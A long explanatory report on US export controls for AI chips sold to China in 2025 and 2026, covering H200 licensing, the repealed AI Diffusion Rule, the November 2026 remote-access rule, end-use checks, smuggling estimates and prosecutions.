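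BIS also set conditions on the models that such a company trains on the chips. The company may not share a model's weights with users it did not disclose in its licence application unless BIS agrees, and it may not let barred organisations use the model remotely. Read literally, the first condition would prevent a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of a model trained on H200s. Alibaba, which reportedly has a licence, rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its models. BIS would have trouble enforcing the condition because a model's weights do not reliably show which chips it was trained on, and a company could claim to have used Huawei processors.

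Before April 2025, a Chinese company could buy H20s without accepting any of these conditions. An H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20, but it still needs a licence, so BIS can set terms for its use. This is an advantage of moving the licensing threshold but not the control threshold. The size of the advantage depends on whether BIS can detect violations of those terms.

### What the laboratory can test

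The independent laboratory that checks each shipment chooses a representative sample and confirms that the chips' TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the exporter stated. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the laboratory to be headquartered in the United States and to do the testing there. The laboratory may not own a stake in any party to the sale or earn anything from the export except its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and the exporter must then find another before using the policy again.

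These tests can establish a chip model's specifications. If a company had raised a model's performance without disclosing it, the laboratory would probably find out, since the change would affect every chip of that model. A few faster chips hidden in a large shipment would be harder to catch. If 100 chips in a batch of 10,000 were faster than declared, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60 per cent of the time. BIS did not set a sample size. But an established manufacturer would risk a great deal by hiding a few faster chips, and the H200's specifications were public long before the rule.

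The laboratory does not see the chips after they leave the country, so it cannot tell whether a buyer in Shenzhen has installed them at the address on the application or is renting them to a company that works for the Chinese army. For this, BIS relies on what the companies report. Cloud customers describe themselves to the buyer, the buyer reports to the exporter, and the exporter certifies the result. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely "using any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule gives it no right to inspect the buyer's data centre.

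The strictest independent check, testing every shipment, therefore confirms only the type of chip, which was the easiest fact to establish. It may reassure Congress that China is getting H200s and nothing better, but it does not address officials' stated reason for restricting the H20, the worry that the chips could be used in a supercomputer.

### Licences and deliveries in 2026

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy the H200, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any chips. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting, describes three more approvals in July for Nvidia and AMD chips. One went to a unit of ZTE, a telecoms company that pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American equipment to Iran.

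Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, told a House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 so far. He had given Congress a list of the applications and their status, but it is confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how often case-by-case review ends in a refusal. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler's "very small quantity" included chips sent to Hong Kong as well as the mainland. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) points to continued scrutiny by both governments.

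The larger obstacle was the Chinese government, which had blocked imports of the H200. In August it began to admit small numbers under its own case-by-case licensing system, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but the Chinese government wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers grow.

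This leaves the companies with few places to put the chips. The January rule offers case-by-case review only for users in China or Macau, so a data centre in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial. Hong Kong is one of the few places that satisfy both governments. American export rules treat it as part of China, and Chinese regulators have told the companies that they may ship there because it has a separate customs system. But Tom's Hardware reports in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that Hong Kong cannot supply enough electricity. A server with eight H200s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips would need around 125 megawatts before cooling.

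The deliveries made little difference to Nvidia's revenue. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 20,000 H200s would bring in $600 million. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the company's forecast for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products in China.

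BIS tightened other parts of the chip rules in November 2026, but Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes does not include the policy on H200-class exports.

### The dispute over selling to China

In the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It meant the conditions to keep China from overtaking the United States in computing capability. A country well behind the United States in total computing power can still have enough to design a missile, so this aim is more modest than the one BIS set out in 2022 and 2023, when it wanted to keep chips of this class away from Chinese weapons designers altogether.

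Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that licensed sales preserve American influence in China and that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) describes both positions. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

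Events in 2026 count against Huang's argument, because Beijing protected Huawei's market even though Washington allowed the sales. But these events do not show that the sales are harmless. The 200,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent may buy have as much TPP as about 1.3 million H20s. So few have arrived mainly because of Chinese industrial policy, which Beijing could change without consulting Washington.

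The criticism in Congress comes from both parties. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into a bargaining chip in talks with China. He also complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. AsiaOne cites an earlier Reuters report that the department had held back more than 100 proposed additions. One was ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory maker that could help replace the HBM that BIS restricted in 2024. Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important.

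Bill Huizenga, a Republican, objected to the May guidance because it seemed to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler answered that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves. Huizenga called this "unacceptable".

Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records similar anger in December. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door to China "slammed shut" if advanced chips were getting through. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profit before national security and asked why the government had allowed it. Some members of Congress have proposed bills to bar sales of newer chips, which would take the decision away from licensing officers.

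Case-by-case review lets those officers question a buyer's list of remote users or refuse a doubtful customer, but only if they have time. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter say Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales more quickly.

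## Limits on total computing power and remote access, 2025 to 2026

The thresholds in 3A090 apply to one chip at a time, so they do not limit how many chips a single user can use. They also apply to shipments, but a company that rents computing power never receives a chip. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on thousands of H100s in Malaysia without anyone needing a licence, as long as a non-Chinese company owned the data centre.

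The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried to limit total computing power in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which set allowances for most of the world. It never enforced that rule, and in November 2026 it issued a narrower one, which limits how much computing power foreign data centres can supply to Chinese companies without a licence.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

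*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley Rein, 2026) traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through a cloud service is not subject to the EAR. BIS confirmed this view in 2014. A cloud customer sends in data and gets back results, while the chip stays where it is. Similarly, BIS did not consider it an export when foreigners used a program on an American server, if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

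After October 2022, the opinion allowed Chinese companies to use chips they could not buy. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Financial Times report on iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company. The controls stopped iFlytek from buying Nvidia's A100 chips, but it could still rent them through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

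In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was concerned that China could use cloud services to undermine the controls, and asked for comments on how to deal with customers who use those services to develop large models. The headquarters test in the same rule stopped Chinese companies from freely buying chips for their own data centres abroad, but they could still rent space in data centres owned by others.

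In May 2025 BIS warned that exporters might need a licence to supply a cloud company that trained models for Chinese customers. The warning applied only if the exporter also knew that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and few chip sellers could know how a cloud company's customers would use their models.

Some members of Congress doubted that BIS had enough authority over cloud services. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

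### The country allowances of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send chips in 3A090.a anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement according to the destination. Commentators described the result as three tiers of countries:

- **Tier 1:** the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally receive chips without a licence.
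- **Tier 2:** most other countries, including India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland and Switzerland. BIS gave each an allowance of computing power.
- **Tier 3:** Macau and the D:5 countries, including China. BIS presumed that it would deny licences.

BIS measured the allowances in aggregate TPP, the TPP of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. A tier 2 country's basic allowance for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. For comparison, Elon Musk's xAI installed about 100,000 H100s at a single site in Tennessee in 2024.

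Small orders did not count towards the country's allowance. A licence exception for low processing performance let each buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year. According to a summary on JD Supra, buyers had to certify that they met the conditions and tell BIS when they reached the limit. BIS also wanted notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more under the exception.

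Larger data-centre companies could apply to become validated end users, which BIS would vet in advance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two kinds of authorisation. Companies from the United States or certain partner countries could get a universal authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. Companies from other countries, except those under arms embargoes, could get a national authorisation to build in particular locations, with a limit that rose every quarter.

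| Amount under the AI Diffusion Rule | Aggregate TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment that required advance notice | 3,200,000 | 202 |
| One buyer's yearly exception | 26,900,000 | 1,699 |
| A tier 2 country's basic allowance, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| National validated end user's limit by the end of 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

These allowances addressed a weakness of limits on single chips, which a buyer could get round by ordering more chips of a permitted kind. But to apply them, BIS would have had to keep a running count of what every exporter had sent to each country and know which buyers were really separate. Ten front companies in one country could each have used the yearly exception and together imported almost 17,000 H100s without a licence. Anthropic, which supported the rule, asked the government in April 2025 to lower the exception because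 smugglers might exploit it.

### The control on model weights

ECCN 4E091, the Diffusion Rule's control on unpublished model weights, was the only US export control aimed at AI models themselves. It applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the October 2023 executive order. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with an exception for companies based in tier 1 countries. The control also covered some models that foreign developers trained on controlled chips.

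A developer can estimate the number of operations with a common formula:

Training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

For each token of training data, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just above the limit.

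BIS used computing power as a stand-in for risk, as it does with chips, so it did not have to test the model for dangerous abilities. In this case, though, it could have examined a finished product.

Outsiders would also have had trouble checking how much computation a training run used. Anyone with a copy of the weights can count them, but cannot tell from the file how many tokens the developer used. A developer who wanted to stay below 10^26 operations could have under-reported the total, and BIS would have needed the training records or the data centre's logs to find out.

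BIS did not control published weights and did not want to restrict closed models weaker than the best open ones, so it expected to raise the limit as open models improved. But as training methods improved, it would have had to lower the limit to keep controlling the same abilities.

### Criticism and repeal

Nvidia argued that the Diffusion Rule would damage American leadership in AI by restricting sales to most of the world. Microsoft wanted customers in allied countries moved out of tier 2 and warned that countries in that tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected because BIS had put 10 EU members in tier 1 and the other 17 in tier 2, although the EU is a single market.

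On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS argued that the rule would have held back innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The second objection is strong, since the allowances limited chip exports to Poland and Switzerland to stop chips from reaching China. But dropping the rule left BIS with no limit on how much computing power a Chinese company could rent.

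The administration continued to use parts of the approach in individual deals. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), it made many of the same security and customer checks conditions for particular countries or sales. When it authorised large exports to the Middle East, for example, it imposed "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Officials could fit the terms to each buyer, but other companies could not calculate their allowance in advance.

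Since BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, the United States has had no export control specifically on model weights.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The 132-page document is an interim final rule, so the Commerce Department could put it into force before asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

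The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. (These documents use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order.) Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

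The new control, in section 744.24 of the EAR, requires exporters to get a licence if they know that controlled chips or computers will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and whether the customer uses the chips to train a model or to run one. The D:5 countries include China, the main target, as well as Russia and Iran.

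BIS regulated the chips that make renting out computing power possible, but did not declare the rental itself an export, so Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without wholly overturning it. A licence can become necessary long after the chips have arrived, because the EAR treat a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer. For example, if a data centre in Thailand starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, that counts as a transfer even though the chips have not moved.

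The same legal basis limits what the rule covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rule as covering overseas data centres, and a chip that has never left the United States has not been exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. A Chinese company renting H100s in Virginia therefore seems to fall outside the rule. The Remote Access Security Act could let BIS regulate such rentals.

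A foreign company also cannot escape the control by building American chips into its own equipment. The EAR's *de minimis* provisions can exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value, but Morrison Foerster explains that they do not apply when someone knows of a prohibited data-centre use.

BIS reviews applications case by case. It is stricter with Chinese companies that want their own data centres abroad, for which the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets a presumption of denial. A Chinese company that would probably fail to get a licence for 1,000 H100s in Malaysia might still be able to rent them from a Malaysian operator. The difference makes some sense because an operator can cut off a tenant but not an owner, though this helps only if the operator knows what the tenant is doing.

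### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The threshold is easy to convert into chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

An operator could supply Chinese customers with 757 H100s without crossing it, but not 758. The number falls as chips get faster.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
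| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 |

Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and five racks are enough to cross the threshold. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, like the one Amazon had announced by early 2024, has about 26 times the permitted computing power.

The threshold limits computing power at any one time, so a customer can do more computation by renting for longer. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second without interruption, 757 of them would need more than four years to reach 10^26 operations. But useful models can take much less computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so 757 of them could provide that many chip-hours in about five months.

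BIS has set the threshold low enough to hinder the largest training projects, but a patient customer could still train a capable model below it. A much lower threshold would also cover many ordinary businesses, since Chinese companies abroad rent chips for translation, customer service and other routine work.

### Linked data centres and shared chips

To stop operators from dividing a large cluster among several buildings, BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres". According to Morrison Foerster, these are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole.

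Suppose a company has two data centres in Malaysia, and each gives Chinese customers remote access to 400 H100s, or about 6.3 million TPP. Each is well below the threshold, but if they are linked, the total is about 12.7 million and the company needs a licence. An inspector could count the chips in both buildings and still misjudge whether it needs one, because that depends on how the company runs its network.

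The rule is harder to apply if the customer divides its work. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies in different countries and run separate experiments on each set. No operator would exceed the threshold, and none would necessarily know about the others. The three data centres would probably not count as linked unless the customer joined them into one system.

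Cloud companies also rarely assign a fixed set of chips to each customer. For example, Chinese customers might share a pool of 2,000 H100s with everyone else. They might use 600 chips on average (9.5 million TPP) and 1,000 on busy days (15.8 million), and in principle they could book the whole pool (31.7 million). The operator has to know which figure to compare with the threshold, and can't determine that from the H100's data sheet.

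It is also unclear how the rule treats several small customers. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s, none comes near the threshold alone, but together they exceed it. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to supplying "an entity" and in another to "companies". Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. It also recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity.

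### Who the customer is and what it runs

To apply the threshold, the operator must know which customers count as Chinese. BIS requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including a search for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or a D:5 country. An operator can easily recognise a subsidiary of a well-known company, but will find it much harder to classify a start-up that is registered in Singapore, keeps most of its engineers in Shanghai and raises money through several investment funds.

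An operator's customer may not be the final user. BIS covers indirect as well as direct access, so an operator could need a licence if it rents chips to a Japanese software company that resells the capacity to a Chinese one. An exporter such as Nvidia or a server maker has to consider the operator's customers, and perhaps their customers, before it ships the hardware.

As with the supercomputer control, the exporter needs a licence only if it has knowledge, which includes awareness of a high probability. A determined customer can exploit this by giving false answers through an intermediary.

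Because commercial recommender systems are exempt, the licence requirement also depends on what the chips are used for. A Chinese video company could rent 5,000 H100s, with about 79 million TPP, to choose clips for its viewers without needing a licence under the new control. If it used 800 of the chips to train a language model at night, the operator would be supplying 12.7 million TPP for a use the exemption does not cover.

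The operator's billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not what the customer calculated. Customers generally expect a cloud company not to read their code or data. An operator can ask for a written statement, or insist on monitoring the work and risk losing the customer.

### Data centres that already serve Chinese customers

Operators that were supplying Chinese companies above the threshold before 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS warns that those that don't will "face future export restrictions". An operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide. A separate provision gives exporters 30 days to complete certain shipments that were already on their way.

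The threat of future restrictions could work even if BIS cannot prove a past violation, because operators need a steady supply of new chips and spare parts. But it also raises the question of whether the earlier rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's assertions about the legal status of past deployments as "significant but contestable". The 2009 and 2014 opinions support operators that bought their own chips and only rented out computing power. They give much less support to data centres owned by Chinese companies, because BIS had required a licence for chips going to those companies since November 2023.

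BIS confirmed that requirement in its guidance of 31 May 2026 but made a concession to such data centres. As Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* points out, until further notice the guidance did not require those that had received chips without a valid licence to stop using them. This concession angered Congressman Bill Huizenga at the July hearing.

The Chinese government criticised the May guidance from the opposite position, although Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers saw it as more a clarification than a new restriction. The November rule seems to reduce the concession. As worded, it now requires a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia to obtain a licence to continue supplying its parent company with more than 12 million TPP.

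### Five countries and an exception for American companies

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil has no 12 million TPP threshold, so even one H100 for a local company needs a licence. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The exception for American companies covers only the licence requirement for the five countries. An American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips more easily than a local competitor, but both are subject to the limit on serving Chinese customers. Exporters who use the exception must file monthly reports, according to Stan.

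The exception is based on the assumption that American owners are less likely to let their chips be diverted. This is plausible for a large cloud company that runs its own buildings and has much to lose. It is less plausible for a small company that a smuggler could register in Delaware, so BIS would need to check who really controls the buyer. The reports may help BIS notice such a company if someone compares them with what is in the data centre.

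BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. It can also put the companies involved on the Entity List. These penalties give the five governments a reason to look for violations, but a government that finds many may confirm that its country is a risk.

### Malaysia's response

Of the countries whose reactions are clearest, Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and approved 117 projects. Four days before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

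On 18 November Johari told operators to comply with the new rule. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), he argued that the rule would give investors clear direction, but planned to ask the United States how it would handle licences and services to third parties. Malaysia had not received evidence that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips in violation of American rules. Johari said "We cannot simply accuse" and wanted to see the shipping documents before acting.

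On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that US companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. His remarks mostly concerned chips leaving Malaysian factories, whereas the November rule controls chips going into data centres and how operators use them.

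The same day, Johari explained that Malaysia was struggling to enforce the American rules because its regulators and customs officials did not have complete records of Nvidia's customers in the country. He asked how Washington expected enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The minister requested a list of the importers, which Malaysia could use to track shipments and check that the chips had not gone on to restricted markets.

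Malaysia had required a permit to export American AI chips since July 2025, but smugglers would not apply for one. Malaysian officials cannot tell whose stock to check unless they know which companies received chips. The United States may not have a complete list either, because most sales to Malaysian companies needed no American licence before November 2026 and many of the chips came directly from Taiwan. Nvidia and the server makers know their own first buyers, and Malaysia has the legal authority to enter the companies' buildings.

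## End-use checks and the diversion of chips, 2022 to 2026

The US government claims authority over American chips wherever they go, but it has no police powers abroad. In Malaysia, for example, local officials can enter a data centre to look for the chips, but US officials need Malaysia's permission. The US government enforces the rules by visiting a small share of buyers, making sellers watch for suspicious customers and prosecuting the smugglers it finds.

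Since 2025 US prosecutors have brought cases involving billions of dollars' worth of chips and servers. The largest dispute, though, concerns Megaspeed, a cloud computing firm in Singapore that had faced no public charges as of early December 2026. Megaspeed bought huge quantities of Nvidia hardware, and American officials have still not explained publicly where all of it went.

### How an end-use check works

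BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-licence check, an official visits the proposed buyer while BIS is considering an application, to find out whether the company exists, does the business it claims to do and has a believable need for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an official asks to see the goods after delivery and compares their serial numbers with the exporter's records.

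BIS can make a pre-licence check only if someone applies for a licence. Before November 2026, a company in Singapore or Malaysia with no Chinese parent could usually receive H100s without one, so BIS had no application to prompt a visit beforehand. It could still ask to see the chips afterwards. Under the 1998 inspection rules, Commerce had to visit every fast computer sent to about 50 countries, but BIS has no such duty for AI chips and chooses which buyers to visit.

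Export control officers, whom BIS posts to American embassies and consulates, make many of the end-use visits. Agents travelling from the United States and commercial staff at embassies make others. Every visit needs the host government's consent. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits, which gives it control over their timing, and sends its own officials along.

In October 2022, on the day it released the first AI chip rule, BIS set two 60-day deadlines to discourage foreign governments from delaying end-use checks. If a government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts to put the company on its Unverified List. Exporters can't use licence exceptions to supply companies on that list, and must get a signed statement from them even for goods that need no licence. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts to move the company to the Entity List,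 which carries much heavier restrictions.

The policy had some early success. In December 2022 BIS removed 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List because the Chinese ministry had allowed the checks. It also moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List after Russia continued to prevent visits. The policy punishes companies for their government's refusal, which gives a government that wants its companies to keep buying American goods a reason to cooperate.

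However, a company can move a few hundred servers in a day, and one with something to hide can use the sixty days' notice to prepare. The policy eventually gets officials into the site, but it doesn't ensure that they will find what was there when they first asked to visit.

### Officers, visits and money

BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks in some 60 countries in fiscal 2023. The checks covered everything it controls, including aircraft parts and chemicals as well as chips. BIS had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad. According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, one officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia in 2025.

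Malaysia alone has approved 117 data-centre projects since 2021. A single officer who did nothing but visit two of them a week would need more than a year to get to them all, and by then the results of the first visits would be out of date.

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal 2025 and about $235 million for fiscal 2026, to cover writing rules and processing licences as well as enforcement. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre business took in that much about every five hours.

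More officers would help, but visits would still not provide continuous supervision. An inspector can confirm that a building exists, that it has enough electricity and cooling for the chips it is supposed to contain, and that machines with the right serial numbers are there on the day of the visit. If the company cooperates, the inspector can also look at its contracts and customer records.

The chance of detecting fake servers depends heavily on who chooses which ones to inspect. Suppose 100 of a data centre's 2,000 servers are fake. An inspector who opens 20 at random has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. If the customer chooses the 20, the chance may be zero.

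Even a perfect count would show only where the chips were on the day of the visit. The inspector could not learn from it who ultimately owned the company through several layers of shareholders, or what a remote customer had computed the week before. In 1999, the GAO reached the same conclusion about visits to check exported computers, and AI chips are easier to share over a network than those computers were.

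### What sellers have to notice

Because BIS can visit so few buyers, it expects sellers to do most of the checking. Sellers must look into warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, and may not deliberately avoid finding out about problems. In May 2025 BIS published a list of red flags for AI chips, including customers with no record of buying such chips before October 2022, delivery addresses unsuitable for a data centre, companies that will not say where their parent is based, and operators that cannot show their site has enough power.

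A seller that sees a red flag has to investigate, and may go ahead with the sale if it finds an innocent explanation. If it cannot find one, it should refuse the order or apply for a licence. A court may treat a seller that ignores red flags as having known the truth, and a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

This system gives sellers a financial reason not to question buyers closely. It also lets smugglers exploit a single careless or dishonest company in the supply chain. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell the finished machines to distributors, data centres or cloud companies. Each company knows its own customer best and may know little about later buyers.

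The Entity List saves sellers some of this work by naming parties to avoid. BIS can add a company without proof of a crime if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against American interests or poses a significant risk of doing so (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments make the decision, joined by the Treasury where appropriate.

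A listing covers only the parties it names, and a buyer can set up a new company faster than officials can list it. BIS wrote its ownership rule of September 2025 partly to address this. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2025), BIS borrowed the 50 per cent test from the Treasury Department's sanctions so that companies could use checks they already made. While the rule is suspended, a seller has to judge an unlisted subsidiary by its red flags.

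### How many chips have reached China?

Published figures for smuggled chips are estimates, because nobody has counted the chips themselves. Sellers know how many they shipped and customs officials know how many they seized, but neither group can trace the smuggled chips that were not caught. The estimates differ in what they count as well as in their results.

The best-known early study is *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for CNAS in 2025. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They relied mainly on press reports and other public evidence, such as resellers' offers.

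That evidence is enough to show that smuggling was not trivial, but it is a much weaker basis for estimating the total. Two newspapers may describe the same deal, or a reseller may advertise chips it does not have, and either would make the estimate too high. The most careful smugglers leave no public trace, which would make it too low. The top of the range is more than ten times the bottom, which fairly reflects how little of the smuggling could be observed.

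If all 140,000 chips had been H100s, they would have had 2.8 times the computing power that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country such as Poland over three years.

In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in about three months, after the US government stopped sales of the H20. That would be about 20,000 chips, assuming $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server. The figure covers only the deals the reporters found, during an unusual period when Chinese buyers had just lost their main legal supply.

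Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, later published a higher estimate. It estimated that chips equivalent to roughly 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of about 290,000 to 1.6 million.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, middle estimate 140,000 |
| Financial Times | About three months of 2025 | Value of the deals it found | At least $1 billion |
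| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | Computing power, in H100s | About 290,000 to 1.6 million, middle estimate 660,000 |

Part of the gap between the CNAS and Epoch AI figures comes from how they were calculated. CNAS counted chips over one year, while Epoch AI added up several years and gave more weight to faster chips. A B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so a smuggler who switched to B200s would raise Epoch AI's figure even without moving more chips.

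Estimates of diversion also depend on how the term is defined. A Chinese company that secretly owns a data centre in Malaysia may hold chips there in violation of American rules, even if the chips never enter China. An estimate of chips under Chinese control would include them, but an estimate of chips smuggled into China would not.

Nvidia disputed the importance of the trade, arguing that building a data centre from smuggled parts makes no technical or economic sense because the company supports only authorised products. Lack of support does make smuggled chips less useful, particularly in large clusters, but the high prices that Chinese buyers paid suggest that they still found the chips worth having.

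Nvidia could probably narrow the range more than anyone else, since it knows its first buyers and gets requests for repairs and software, but it has not published an estimate. McGuire (2026) argues in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the most important purpose of the December 2026 hearings was to learn how many chips had been diverted, and that Nvidia's chief executive "could not, or would not" provide the number. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and has long favoured stricter controls.

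### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

Criminal cases give firmer evidence about a much smaller number of chips. On 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) jointly reported 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Most of what prosecutors have described publicly is still allegation. The table shows the status of four cases when the Justice Department announced each one.

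| Case | Goods | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| California, August 2025 | Nvidia chips including H100s, worth tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s, plus H100s and H200s that agents stopped | Four people charged |
| Texas, December 2025 | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million | One company and its owner had pleaded guilty, two other people charged |
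| New York, March 2026 | Servers worth about $2.5 billion, of which at least $510 million allegedly went to China within weeks | Three people charged |

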